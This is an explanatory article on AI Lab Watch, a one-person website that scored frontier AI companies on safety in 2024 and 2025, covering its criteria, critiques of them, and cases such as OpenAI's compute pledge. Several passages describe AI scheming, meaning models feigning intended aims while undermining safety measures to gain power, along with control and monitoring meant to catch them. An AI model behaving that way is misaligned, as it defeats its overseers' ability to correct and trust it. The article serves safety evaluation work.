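# AI Lab Watch and how it scored frontier AI developers on safety

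## What AI Lab Watch was and who made it

AI Lab Watch was a website that graded leading AI companies on what they were doing to prevent extreme risks from their models. Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes on AI governance, launched it on 30 April 2024, rebuilt its scorecard from scratch in May 2025 and stopped maintaining it in September 2025. He said he worried that future powerful AIs might cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or some comparably permanent loss.

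The companies he graded train the most capable general-purpose models. In the launch post he mostly called them "labs", a common term in the field but an odd one for firms as large as Google and Microsoft. By 2025 he was calling them "AI companies", though "frontier developers" is more exact.

The site's main feature was a table with a column for each company and a row for each broad category, such as risk assessment. Each cell held a percentage. Each category contained a set of criteria, which were individual actions or practices that could earn a company credit. Each category and criterion had a weight, its share of the overall score. A stored copy of AI Lab Watch (2025), with scores up to date as of 13 July, covers Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and the Chinese company DeepSeek. Anthropic came first, with 27%. Readers could click on a row, column or cell for details.

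### The ideas behind the scores

Much of what Stein-Perlman asked of companies was preparation for models more dangerous than the ones they had. That preparation depends largely on a company being able to tell when a model has become dangerous. The usual way to find out is a dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a model could help cause severe harm, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

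These tests are easy to run badly. In *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* (2025), Stein-Perlman describes how Meta ran a set of cyber tests called CyberSecEval 2, got low scores and concluded that current language models were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack and defence. Other researchers then reran the tests but let the model reason step by step and use tools, and the score on one test rose from 5% to 100%. People in the field call drawing out a model's best performance "elicitation", and without it a low score is very little evidence of what the model can do.

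A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. Companies began publishing these documents in September 2023, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, an organisation that itself tests models. Sixteen companies agreed to publish one at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 and four more joined later, but METR counted only twelve that had done so. Safety frameworks were still very new when AI Lab Watch began. Stein-Perlman was writing up DeepMind's on 17 May 2024, less than three weeks after he launched AI Lab Watch.

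Model weights are the trained numbers that make up a model. Anyone with a copy can run and alter the model without being bound by the developer's safeguards. This risk became more pressing during the project's lifetime. Stein-Perlman explains in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* that by August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI were all saying their most powerful models might have dangerous biology capabilities. A company in that position has to stop extremists from misusing the model through its API (the interface through which outsiders send requests to a model on the company's servers) and from getting hold of the weights, because API filters don't apply to a stolen copy.

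A model is scheming if it pretends to have the aims its developers intended while it works against safety measures to gain power. On AI Lab Watch, Stein-Perlman claimed that the models of 2025 showed signs that they would sometimes scheme if they were more capable, and that companies should prepare. He did not claim that those models were already scheming in earnest.

When reading any of the grades, it is important to distinguish a company's commitments, meaning its public promises, from its observed conduct, meaning what outsiders can see it has done. On 10 February 2025, for example, xAI said it planned to release an updated safety policy within three months. It had not done so when Stein-Perlman checked that spring, after the deadline. xAI published a framework later that year, and Stein-Perlman titled his response "xAI's new safety framework is dreadful", according to the entry for *AI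 Lab Watch* in the newsletter directory Reletter.

### An earlier attempt with fifteen scorers

Stein-Perlman had already helped to grade AI companies once. On 27 October 2023, shortly before the first AI Safety Summit, the UK government published a list of 42 recommended practices for frontier AI safety, in nine categories. Six companies released their safety policies the same day, at the government's request. *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, 2023) compared these policies with the list. Stein-Perlman was one of its nine co-authors.

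Fifteen people took part in the scoring, including academics, regulation experts and technical researchers. For each practice, a company got 2 points if its policy met the recommendation, 1 if it possibly did and 0 if it did not, for a maximum of 84. At least two people separately assigned and checked each score. Anthropic scored 82%, Google DeepMind and Microsoft 75%, OpenAI 74%, Amazon 58% and Meta 48%.

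The headline finding was that no company met more than 82% of the practices. That is slightly imprecise, because a "maybe" earned half credit, so the percentages are shares of points. A company with a "maybe" on all 42 practices would have scored 50% without clearly meeting any of them. Only Anthropic had published a policy on what the government called responsible capability scaling, roughly a safety framework. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI lost points mainly in that area. All six companies met the practice "conduct research to advance AI safety", which made the reviewers suspect that the government had worded it too vaguely.

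AI Lab Watch kept the review's percentages and side-by-side comparison but changed most of the rest. Stein-Perlman chose the criteria himself instead of taking them from a government, and he looked at other public information about what the companies were doing as well as their own policy statements. Microsoft scored 75% in the review and 3% on the scorecard twenty-one months later, in July 2025. The drop is probably due to the two measuring different things rather than to a collapse in Microsoft's safety work.

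### One person, no funding

The 2024 project had much less institutional backing than the review. In *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, Stein-Perlman (2024) described it as unincorporated, unfunded, unaffiliated with any organisation or other person, and "just me". Michael Keenan did most of the web development, and friends gave advice, though Stein-Perlman said they did not necessarily endorse the result. The site was in beta. He was spending most of his time on it and said he would decide from feedback whether to continue or mostly drop it.

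In the launch post, he also asked for better criteria, missing sources, volunteers with web skills and an institutional home. He invited readers to pitch him other projects or offer him a job.

Before making AI Lab Watch, Stein-Perlman had written for AI Impacts, a research group, about public support for AI regulation and ways of framing AI strategy. Through 2023, according to his list of forum posts, he published reading lists of ideas for AI labs, a collection of the labs' statements on governance, and notes on each new safety policy as it appeared. The scorecard looks like a continuation of this collecting, with grades added.

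More than a year after the launch, the site was still written in the first person singular and its front page named no parent organisation. Lightcone, the organisation behind the discussion forum LessWrong, designed the better-looking second version, and Stein-Perlman thanks it in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* (2025). He needed to state his lack of affiliation, since one reader who commented there had apparently believed until then that he worked at Anthropic, the company at the top of his table.

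### What he published, and when

Besides the scorecard, AI Lab Watch had resource pages, a blog, and a companion site called AI Safety Claims Analysis. The resource pages collected facts on particular subjects, such as the companies' commitments, and were separate from the grades. The blog carried longer arguments and went out as a Substack newsletter. Many of its posts also appeared on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. Most of the dates below come from Stein-Perlman's newsletter archive.

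| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 April 2024 | Stein-Perlman launches the site with the first scorecard |
| 29 May 2024 | He announces a resource page on companies' commitments |
| 10 July 2024 | He announces a page on integrity incidents and points readers to a recent one on policy advocacy |
| September to November 2024 | Blog posts on dangerous-capability evaluations, on Anthropic's revised framework, on what companies should do and on the state of safety frameworks generally |
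| 26 May 2025 | He publishes the second scorecard and announces AI Safety Claims Analysis |
| 9 June 2025 | He argues on the blog that companies' evaluation reports mostly don't support their claims |
| September 2025 | He publishes the last newsletter issue and stops maintaining the site |

The second scorecard replaced the first. AI Lab Watch's creator announced that he had redone the content from scratch, and he thought the new version was more current and better. Scores from before and after May 2025 therefore come from two different instruments.

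The blog drew directly on the resource pages. The last newsletter issue, *AI companies' policy advocacy (Sep 2025)*, is based on the page about advocacy and describes each company's position on particular bills. It lists Google, Meta and OpenAI as opposed to California's 2024 AI safety bill, SB 1047, Anthropic as neutral on the final version, and Elon Musk, the head of xAI, as in favour. Readers can use this ungraded information without accepting any of Stein-Perlman's weights.

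AI Safety Claims Analysis had a narrower scope. When a company releases a model, it often publishes a report of its dangerous-capability evaluations and concludes that the model is safe in some respect. Stein-Perlman wanted to check whether the results supported that conclusion, and he thought that for OpenAI's model o3 they did not. OpenAI said that its models did not meaningfully help novices create biological threats. It reported four biology evaluations. The model did so well on the first that OpenAI called the test close to saturation, and it matched or substantially beat human experts on the other three. Such a model might still be of little use to a novice, but OpenAI had not explained how these results supported its conclusion, or what result would have changed its mind.

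As far as Stein-Perlman knew, this was almost the only analysis of its kind. He launched the companion site in beta and planned to extend it to companies' safeguards and to safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe to use.

### What he wanted it to do

Stein-Perlman published AI Lab Watch without a sharp goal, largely to find out from the feedback whether the project was worth continuing and what it should be for. He said so in reply to a commenter, ixex, who had asked under the launch post whether the plan was for public grades to embarrass the companies into improving. The original goal had involved getting attention, but some weeks before the launch he realised that he was not on track to get it and decided to publish anyway.

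Another commenter, yanni kyriacos, suggested keeping the detailed version and adding a simplified one that people would share, as an animal-welfare group in Australia does before elections. Stein-Perlman agreed that a version designed to attract attention would be simpler, but thought it would also need better-justified criteria with wider appeal and less focus on existential risk. A credible organisation would have to run it, or at least endorse and promote it. The scoring would have to come from "legible experts", people whose expertise an outsider can recognise, ideally following a set procedure.

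Much of that list describes the 2023 review, which used a government standard and had fifteen scorers working to a common scale. He knew this alternative from experience but could not easily build it alone. He also judged that the site would still get little public attention even if it got a thousand times more. He preferred to wait for someone else to fill the gap, which he expected soon.

Kyriacos wondered whether Stein-Perlman had inside information or was engaging in wishful thinking, and ixex argued that improving the existing site was probably better than waiting for another, especially if he could find an institution to house it. Stein-Perlman's expectation had some basis, since another commenter mentioned that an organisation called SaferAI had meant to launch a ratings site that same April, though it had not yet published anything. The point about finding an institution seems to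 me the stronger objection, because Stein-Perlman was asking for one in the post itself, and a well-known host would have supplied some of the credibility he said he lacked.

The project ended up with a more specialised role. By May 2025, Stein-Perlman was saying that he mostly saw the scorecard as a collection of information and did not feel great about the numbers. That summer, in a newsletter issue that Reletter excerpts, he described AI Safety Claims Analysis as mostly a reference work for AI safety professionals. He seems to have been comfortable with a small readership. In an undated note on his LessWrong posts in general, he attributed about half of their impact to informing people, and most of that half to readers who came because someone had sent them a link or who would have read the post anyway.

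## Choosing what to score

Stein-Perlman graded companies on their actions and wanted criteria that both mattered for safety and revealed something about the company. These aims can conflict because a lot of important safety work is invisible to outsiders. On the front page of AI Lab Watch in 2025, he warned that his criteria were not exhaustive and that some important variables were hard to measure.

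A list of actions also leaves out a company's circumstances. Linch, commenting under Stein-Perlman's launch post, was unsure how much credit to give reasonable-looking behaviour when a company had incentives to behave otherwise. The site ranked OpenAI and Anthropic as the least bad companies, but Linch thought their position in the industry was really bad for safety. Google DeepMind belongs to a company with many other sources of revenue, and its staff hold shares whose value, at least in the short term, mostly depends on things other than AI. Stein-Perlman did not reply. Incentives may well predict a company's behaviour under pressure better than its current policies do, but they don't fit easily into a list of possible actions, because they depend partly on things a company can't easily change, such as who owns it.

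### The first list

Comments under the launch post mention seven categories in the first scorecard: risk assessment, training, deployment, security, internal governance, scalable alignment and alignment program. The scorecard may have had other categories. The comments also describe some of the criteria, but they don't give the category weights.

Under risk assessment, a company could earn credit for promising to assess a model's risks before deployment and for doing so. Another criterion was giving third parties access to models for dangerous-capability evaluations. A commenter, Larks, cited an article reporting that only Google DeepMind had given the UK's AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, access to a model before release. Stein-Perlman replied that this was relevant to his criterion but that DeepMind shouldn't get too much credit. The Institute seemed to have received only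 a version with safety training and safety filters. A model like that refuses many dangerous requests, so testers learn less about what it could do for someone who got around the safeguards or stole the weights.

The training category included red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and work on scalable oversight, or ways of supervising AI on tasks that people can't easily check. Deployment covered how a company released its models and what it did to stop misuse. Internal governance included policies on whistleblowers and on non-disparagement agreements, contracts that stop people from criticising a company. The alignment program category covered whether a company published research on getting models to pursue their developers' intended aims.

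### Hendrycks's objections

In May 2024, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, posted a long critique under the LessWrong copy of the launch post. He thought the scorecard was too quirky, and not "ecumenical" enough, to put social pressure on companies. He mostly objected to the choice of criteria, but he also disliked the credit for voluntary promises and thought the security scores looked backward.

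Stein-Perlman thanked him and called the feedback very helpful. He said he had some factual disagreements, which he might add later. He also offered to write a detailed defence if readers said the critique had made them suspect the project was full of mistakes. He did not go through the objections one by one in that exchange.

Hendrycks's broadest complaint was that the site claimed to be about "extreme risks" but mostly graded preparation for rogue AI, meaning systems that escape human control. He thought that even the risk assessment criteria gave biological catastrophe less priority than scheming. He wanted the site to say up front that it treated loss of control as the main extreme risk.

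He also doubted that the criteria served this narrower purpose well. Many people who worry about rogue AI think a model could escape while its developer is still training it, so he would have given about half the priority to reducing risk at that stage. He would also have looked at what companies planned to do about AI that automates AI research, since such AI could very quickly lead to much more powerful systems.

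The complaint about labelling seems right. A company could do excellent work to reduce the risk from biological weapons and still get a poor grade, and a reader who took the site for a general safety tracker would misunderstand why. The emphasis is still defensible, because someone worried about existential catastrophe, as Stein-Perlman was, could reasonably put loss of control first. He came closest to answering the complaint when he remarked that a version for the wider public would need less focus on existential risk.

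Hendrycks also thought that Stein-Perlman was counting alignment work three times. A company got points under training if someone there worked on scalable oversight, and the same work would tend to raise its scores for scalable alignment and alignment program. Within training, this criterion earned twice as many points as red teaming, which Hendrycks considered easier to assess. A company didn't have to use scalable oversight on the big models it trained and deployed to get the points. He added that companies could easily present research towards superintelligence as scalable oversight, and so earn safety points for making their models more capable.

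Counting alignment research three times hides how large a share of the total it gets. It might deserve a large share, but readers who see three separate categories in the weights may assume that they measure three separate things, when a single research team could be raising the scores in all three.

It was also unclear what counted as alignment research. The site said that other labs near the frontier published "basically no alignment research". Hendrycks replied that Meta had published dozens of papers it called alignment, and that they weren't very different from papers like Anthropic's on Constitutional AI, a method in which a model criticises and revises its own answers using written principles. He regarded such work as general capabilities research, but thought Stein-Perlman needed to explain where the line was. It couldn't depend on whether the researchers came from the effective altruism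 movement, and it probably shouldn't depend on whether "alignment" was in the title. The line is hard to draw with a checklist, because a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can make it both safer and more useful.

Hendrycks objected that the internal governance scores seemed to depend heavily on whether a company was a non-profit or a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. He thought public benefit status mainly made a company harder to sue, and that Mark Zuckerberg already controlled Meta so firmly that shareholders were unlikely to sue him successfully for neglecting their interests. He also thought that older companies such as Microsoft and Google had more processes to stop a leader from acting alone, and that their chief executives were easier to fire than OpenAI's. He was presumably thinking of November 2023, when OpenAI's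 board dismissed Sam Altman, who returned within days.

The other governance criteria puzzled him too. By his reading, whistleblower policies earned 30% of the points, although he recalled that California law already gave whistleblowers many protections. Avoiding non-disparagement agreements earned another 20%. A company got no points for having a chief risk officer or an internal audit committee, which are ordinary ways for a large firm to manage risk.

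Some of these criteria are easier to defend than Hendrycks allowed. Whistleblower laws generally protect people who report illegal conduct, but a company could take grave risks with AI without breaking any law. In that case, a contract that forbids criticism would silence the people who knew about the danger. At the end of May 2024, Stein-Perlman listed good commitments that no company had made. One was a promise never to use such contracts except to protect trade secrets and dangerous information.

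He soon expressed similar doubts about legal form. Anthropic had set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust to choose some of its directors. According to his newsletter archive, on 27 May 2024 he published a post titled "Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless", in which he asked the company to share the details. Two weeks later he wrote about Anthropic's certificate of incorporation and concluded that most questions about the trust remained. Checking whether a company has an unusual legal structure is much easier than checking whether anyone could use it to stop the chief executive.

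Finally, Hendrycks wanted to score companies on how they responded to legislation. His organisation had co-sponsored SB 1047, the California bill, and he had seen some AI companies oppose it much more strongly than others. He suspected that companies' responses to legislation separated good companies from bad ones better than most of the existing criteria did. A commenter on another of Stein-Perlman's posts, *Questions for labs*, similarly argued that a lab with slightly worse internal governance but a better influence on government could be more responsible overall.

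There is a good case for this, because a law can bind every company, so a developer that helps defeat a useful one may do more harm than its own policies prevent. But grading conduct on SB 1047 would also require judging whether it was a good bill, and Hendrycks was not neutral on that. Much lobbying also happens in private. Stein-Perlman replied that if there was a good write-up of the companies' policy advocacy, he would link to it and maybe defer to it. He then made his own resource page on the subject, but still did not grade companies' conduct on legislation.

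### The problem with open weights

The objection that got the fullest answer was about companies that publish their model weights. Hendrycks thought the name "deployment" suggested a category about output filters, but that in practice Stein-Perlman was penalising companies for open release, which was not clearly bad at the time. He also disputed the site's statement that Meta released all its weights. Meta was holding back many image and video models because of deepfakes, so it was evidently weighing some risks against benefits.

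Another commenter, who had earlier given Stein-Perlman feedback on the project, at first thought Hendrycks was wrong about the penalty. After looking at the criteria again, the commenter agreed with him and called it a bug.

A company could meet the first deployment criterion by keeping its most powerful models private, offering them through an API, or naming a specific risk-assessment result that would make it stop releasing weights. A company with a sensible rule about when to stop could therefore release a low-risk model's weights and still get credit.

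The remaining criteria left no such room, because they included particular countermeasures, such as enforcement against users who break the rules and "know your customer" checks, in which a company verifies who is using its model. A company can do these things when every request passes through its own servers, but not once it has published the weights, because people can then run the model without an account.

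Suppose two companies have the same fairly weak model, and both have good evidence that it can't help anyone cause a catastrophe. One publishes the weights, with a clear rule for when it would stop publishing them. The other sells access through an API and verifies its customers. The second company gets more points, even though its checks prevent no catastrophe. The commenter similarly argued that the countermeasures weren't worthwhile for the low-risk models of the time, yet a company seemed to need them already in place to get points.

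The commenter thought that publishing the weights of Meta's Llama 3 70B would be good if it was part of a good overall policy, set no bad precedent and leaked no secrets about the model's architecture. As a fix, the commenter proposed giving credit to a company that had a credible plan to introduce the countermeasures once its models were powerful enough to need them.

Stein-Perlman accepted that the current version was flawed. He had put little effort into this part because he didn't think it would change any company's score. He also noticed that parts of his site said the criteria required keeping weights private, which contradicted the principle he had just accepted.

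For the customer checks, Stein-Perlman suggested another way to earn the points. A company could show that it was prepared to introduce the checks and name the level of capability or risk at which it would do so, as long as that level wasn't too high. This would have fixed the problem for a company with a well-reasoned policy, but a company might then have earned points just by saying that it would act later. A demonstration would be stronger evidence, but he thought a company might sometimes have good reason not to have prepared one yet, especially if its models were behind the frontier.

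He also raised a stranger case, in which a company knowingly makes a risky release because it believes that informing or frightening people will do more good than the release does harm. He thought a perfectly responsible company could conceivably do this, and perhaps it should get full points. But each exception makes the criteria longer and harder to understand. The commenter suspected that any scorecard requiring specific countermeasures would be somewhat arbitrary. That seems correct, because the right precaution depends on the model, and Stein-Perlman was applying one list to every company.

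### The second list

In October 2024, Stein-Perlman published a post called "What AI companies should do", subtitled "Some rough ideas". The second scorecard came seven months later and had seven categories, each with a short description of what companies should do.

Risk assessment was again one of them. Stein-Perlman wanted companies to run dangerous-capability evaluations and uplift experiments to find out whether their models had dangerous capabilities, or how close they were. In an uplift experiment, researchers compare how well people do a task with and without a model's help. This directly tests whether a novice would get any real help, which OpenAI's biology results for o3 had left unclear. Companies need to know how close a model is because safeguards take time to build. He also wanted companies to prepare to check whether models would act well in high-stakes situations. This requires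 a different kind of test, because a model may be able to do something terrible but never do it.

The category on preventing risks from scheming was based on the assumption that a company might not be able to reliably stop its models from scheming, so it should prepare to catch some of the schemers and to deploy potentially scheming models safely. Stein-Perlman was especially concerned about internal deployment, when a company uses a model for its own work. A model that writes the company's code and runs its experiments may have many chances to interfere with safety measures, and people outside the company may not know that the model exists. Catching even one model scheming would give the company a concrete reason to restrict it and look for others.

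Researchers use "control" to mean methods meant to keep a model from doing serious harm even if it is trying to. Stein-Perlman looked for these methods when he read companies' safety frameworks. He was pleased that DeepMind's updated framework covered control and deceptive alignment, roughly the pretence involved in scheming. DeepMind described monitoring a model as one safeguard and testing the control measures as a way to argue that the model was safe to use. He was much less happy with OpenAI's rewritten framework of April 2025, which he described in his newsletter as clearly better than the old one but "totally inadequate, especially for misalignment risks".

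To score well on boosting safety research, a company should do research on extreme risks and publish it so that other companies can use it. Otherwise, a method that works may make only that company's models safer, and another company's models could still cause a catastrophe. Stein-Perlman has noted that labs sometimes don't let their researchers publish their work. A company should also mentor outside researchers and give them deep access to its models. This could, for example, let them study a model's internal workings or train it further, which they can't do through an ordinary chat window.

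The misuse prevention category covered stopping people from using models through an API to cause catastrophes. Companies should prepare to do this "once models are capable of enabling catastrophic harm". This wording is closer to the fix the commenter had proposed a year earlier, since it ties the safeguards to what a model can do. Neither the wording nor the scores show how Stein-Perlman would have treated a well-reasoned release of weights. Meta scored 0% in this category in July 2025, but so did xAI, Microsoft and DeepSeek.

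Under the security category, a company should be ready to protect its model weights and code by the time AI massively speeds up research and development, even against top-priority operations by the most capable cyber institutions. These are probably the intelligence agencies of major powers. If a company's AI could do years of research in months, a thief who took the weights could gain the same advantage. Secure systems also take a long time to build, so a company can't wait until its model is worth stealing. DeepMind's updated framework recommended a level of security for each level of capability, but Stein-Perlman thought those security levels were low.

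Under risk information sharing, companies should disclose incidents, risks and capabilities. Governments and other developers can't prepare for dangers that only one company knows about. However, companies should keep some capabilities research to themselves, presumably because it could help everyone build dangerous systems sooner. A company therefore wouldn't necessarily do well by publishing everything. In *AI companies' commitments*, Stein-Perlman also argued that a lab which identifies a good action should announce it and, where relevant, demonstrate that it is doing it, partly because this makes the lab more likely to follow through.

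The last category was planning. A company should plan for the possibility that dangerous capabilities appear soon and that safety isn't easy. Its plans should cover how to test and improve the safety of its own systems, and how to use those systems to make the world safer. A company that expects to have plenty of time may have no idea what to do if dangerous capabilities appear sooner.

Stein-Perlman described more fully what he wanted in a short review on LessWrong. He thought a responsible developer should talk about the "crazy situation" it was in, the costs and benefits of its options, what it would do in different circumstances and how it saw the risks. In his view, no lab had done this, and he specifically said that Anthropic's essay on its core views about AI safety didn't count. He didn't think a responsible developer should pause on its own.

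### What changed

The table matches each category in the first scorecard with the category in the second that is closest in subject. Categories in the same row may still contain quite different criteria.

| First scorecard | Second scorecard |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Risk assessment |
| Deployment | Misuse prevention |
| Security | Preparation for extreme security |
| Alignment program | Boosting safety research |
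| Training | No close match |
| Scalable alignment | No close match |
| Internal governance | No close match |
| No close match | Scheming risk prevention |
| No close match | Risk information sharing |
| No close match | Planning |

In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman gave no reasons for dropping or adding particular categories. Some of the changes fit Hendrycks's objections quite well, but that doesn't show Stein-Perlman made them in response.

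The second version made the focus on rogue AI easier to see. Scheming had its own category, with 21% of the total weight, compared with 12% for misuse prevention. A reader more concerned about biological weapons could now see roughly how far the author disagreed. Automated AI research, which Hendrycks had wanted to hear more about, also appeared in the description of the security category.

The second scorecard had fewer headings for alignment research, which reduced the risk of counting the same work more than once. Some overlap was still possible, because a company that published good research on catching AIs that scheme might reasonably expect credit under both "scheming" and "boosting safety research". Stein-Perlman's description specified research focused on extreme risks, which would help exclude papers about making chatbots more pleasant to use, but someone still had to decide which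 papers qualified.

After AI Lab Watch dropped internal governance as a category, a company's legal form no longer had an obvious place in the grade, and neither did whistleblower policies or non-disparagement agreements. Losing the last two seems worse, because they are concrete actions that a company can take quickly and they affect whether the public will hear about a problem.

The 2025 category for risk information sharing covers part of what another commenter had asked for in 2024, which was a row called "Transparency" to show whether a company encouraged whistleblowing, reported bad news about safety as well as good, and gave the public enough information to judge its safety culture and governance. Stein-Perlman asked what a company could publish to demonstrate an adequate safety culture, and said criteria should ideally be objective and involve few judgement calls that outsiders can't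 follow. The commenter suggested anonymous surveys of employees' attitudes to safety, regular blog posts in which staff and directors aired their disagreements, and public reports on how much computing power the safety teams had actually used. The description of the 2025 category covers incidents, risks and capabilities but doesn't mention culture or governance.

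## Gathering evidence from documents and conduct

Stein-Perlman graded each company against his criteria using what he called "public information on what they're doing" on the front page of AI Lab Watch, though he also asked the companies some questions. The public information included safety frameworks, published research, stated policies, and reports of what the companies had done. It also included system cards, in which developers describe a new model and the safety tests they ran on it.

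Other people can check public evidence, and sometimes they know more than the person who collected it. *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* (Stein-Perlman, 2024) at first left out some outside testing of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Stein-Perlman corrected the error after Mary Phuong, a researcher at Google DeepMind, told him about it. But if only public evidence counts, a company gets no credit for good work it keeps private.

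### Promising, doing and being ready

The first scorecard had two criteria on risk assessment, one for promising to do it and one for doing it. A company could meet the first criterion with a public statement, but the second required some public sign that it had run the tests.

A company could also get credit for showing that it could put a safeguard in place when needed. Stein-Perlman suggested this for customer identity checks, as an alternative to already having them. This kind of credit became much more important in the second scorecard, where he asked companies to "prepare" for something in four of the seven category descriptions. It is probably the hardest kind to judge, because the safeguard may not exist yet. The evidence might be a plan, a threshold for acting on it or, at best, a successful trial.

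Hendrycks thought the first scorecard gave far too many points for voluntary commitments, which he called "easily breakable" and didn't think anyone should trust. But in the same comment he was surprised to see Microsoft on 1%. He argued that all the companies were checking their models for the relevant hazards because they had all signed the voluntary commitments that the White House arranged in 2023. He was inferring what the companies did from what they had promised, which he had warned against.

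The commenter who spotted the problem with open weights had wanted to give credit for a credible plan. In a further reply, someone called it "thorny" if a company could get points just by saying it would do something. They argued that this should never be enough for security, and that a company should have to demonstrate that its model weights are actually secure. They couldn't think of a fully convincing way to demonstrate a mere capacity for security. The closest was to set up a server for running models and have well-resourced professional hackers try and fail to break into it, which would be reasonable evidence for part of what a company needs.

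I think security does deserve stricter treatment, because a company that improves its security too late can't get stolen weights back. Checking customers' identities is less urgent. A company that already controls access to its model can start doing so fairly quickly, and if it starts a month late, it can still cut off the customers it is worried about.

Stein-Perlman still thought promises were useful, and when he announced his page on commitments, he suggested ways to make better ones. A company that doubts a danger is real can promise to act if particular warning signs appear. If a measure is costly and achieves little unless every frontier developer adopts it, a company can promise to adopt it if the others do, and explain what assurance it would need from them. Conditional promises like these are easier to make but harder to score, because a company can keep one for years without doing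 anything.

### OpenAI's pledge of computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute means computing power, mostly from specialised chips for training and running models.

On 4 May 2024, Hendrycks complained that the scorecard didn't reflect OpenAI's compute commitment, which he called a huge "hard commitment" worth about 20% of the company's budget. Stein-Perlman replied that the promise was much smaller than it sounded, because it covered a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, spread over four years, while the industry's use of compute was growing exponentially.

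Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by then. The team would be due 20 units in all, or 5 a year if OpenAI spread them evenly. If the company used 100 units in the first year and doubled its use every year, the team's 5 units would be about 0.6% of the 800 used in the fourth. This made-up example illustrates why Stein-Perlman said the minimum consistent with the promise was "quite little". He added that he would be glad to see a company commit 20% of its compute to safety, or even 5%.

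Hendrycks replied that he had heard privately that OpenAI employees outside the team had complained it had too much compute. He had also heard that people on the team described their share as a real strategic asset.

Less than three weeks later, Kahn (2024) reported in Fortune, in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that the team had never received anything close to the promised amount. About half a dozen anonymous sources told him that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, including spare capacity between the quarterly budget rounds. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team and had just resigned, wrote publicly that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI, which had disbanded the team by then, did not respond to Fortune's questions.

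Both accounts may be true. A team of about 25 people could have enough chips to annoy its colleagues and still have far less than a fifth of what the company had secured. But Kahn had more sources, and Leike's public statement partly supports their account.

Stein-Perlman was right not to give the pledge much credit, and he could see that it was weak without inside information. But he could not have learned from its wording that the team was short of chips. It is also unclear when OpenAI broke its promise. One of Kahn's sources said the company had never explained how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and the rest in the fourth. Under the second schedule, OpenAI could have given the team very little in 2024 and still claimed to be on schedule.

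After the team ended, a commenter asked whether OpenAI's score for its alignment program should be zero. The score probably shouldn't be zero on a criterion about published research, since the team's papers still existed. But the commenter had a point, because papers are evidence of what a company's researchers have done, and they remain on the record after the researchers leave.

### Google's security

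Hendrycks had called the security scores backward because Google and Microsoft had spent years protecting valuable assets, including their cloud services, while OpenAI and Anthropic were start-ups. Stein-Perlman also had the impression that Google's security was better than OpenAI's and Anthropic's, but said it was hard to judge a company's security using objective criteria based on public information. He had put disclaimers about this in several places, including the homepage, and was "extremely interested" in suggestions.

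Hendrycks gave the example of YubiKeys, small physical devices that Google's staff needed to log in, which make stolen passwords much less useful. He said other companies did not even use these reliably. He wasn't sure what a good checklist would contain, but thought it might be possible to make one.

A longer checklist would help only if companies published the answers. They have good reasons not to describe their defences in detail, since attackers would read the description too. Stein-Perlman later wrote that a company can't simply choose to demonstrate how secure it is. This also makes cooperation harder, because each company may suspect its competitors of cutting corners.

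In 2024 the site's maintainer, Stein-Perlman, and his main critic agreed that Google's score was misleading, but it stayed misleading because neither had public evidence that would correct it. Stein-Perlman could have raised the score based on his general impression. That might have made it more accurate, but readers would have had to trust his impression instead of checking his sources.

The second scorecard mostly avoided this problem by using a much higher standard: whether companies were preparing for the most capable attackers in the world. In July 2025, AI Lab Watch gave DeepMind 5% for this, Anthropic 3% and everyone else 0%. Google could be far better than its competitors at ordinary security and still be nowhere near ready for a determined intelligence agency, so the low score no longer conflicts with what Hendrycks had argued. But readers can learn very little from these scores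 about which company is safest from ordinary criminals. In *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, Stein-Perlman used a scale on which protection against theft by criminals is roughly level 3 and protection against the strongest attackers is level 5. He thought level 3 was appropriate for the models of August 2025. A company could reach level 3 and still score almost nothing on a scorecard designed around level 5.

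### Early access for British testers

In spring 2024, Politico reported that OpenAI and Meta were about to release new models without letting the UK's AI Safety Institute test them first. Anthropic had not given the institute early access either. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, told Politico that testing before deployment was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Many people concluded that the companies had broken a promise to the British government.

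Stein-Perlman suspected they had never made one. He thought the claim came from a session on safety testing at the AI Safety Summit in November 2023, which had produced no specific commitments.

The UK government's press release from the summit's last day, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, mostly supports him. The government announced a plan for testing models before and after deployment and wrote that governments and companies had "a crucial role to play", but it did not name any company as having promised to hand over its next model. In their statements for the release, the heads of DeepMind and Anthropic only welcomed the institute and said they looked forward to working with it. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, called the plan a "historic agreement", and Infosecurity Magazine ran the heading "Eight AI Firms Agreed for Pre-Deployment Testing of Their Models".

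The companies may have promised more in private. In an online discussion of the affair, one person remembered hearing from many people in AI policy, including some at the institute, that such commitments existed. Another thought critics should hold companies only to promises they had made, because otherwise companies would have less reason to keep their word. I agree that it would be unfair to mark a company down for breaking a promise no one can show it made. But the companies must have known that people believed they had made this one. Stein-Perlman was confused about why they hadn't cleared it up.

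Stein-Perlman had already discounted DeepMind's sharing of models with outside groups, the only recent case he knew of, because the models still had safeguards. In late May he added that the groups, apparently including the institute, had tested Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Only 1.0 Ultra had safety filters, but DeepMind did not let the testers train either model further.

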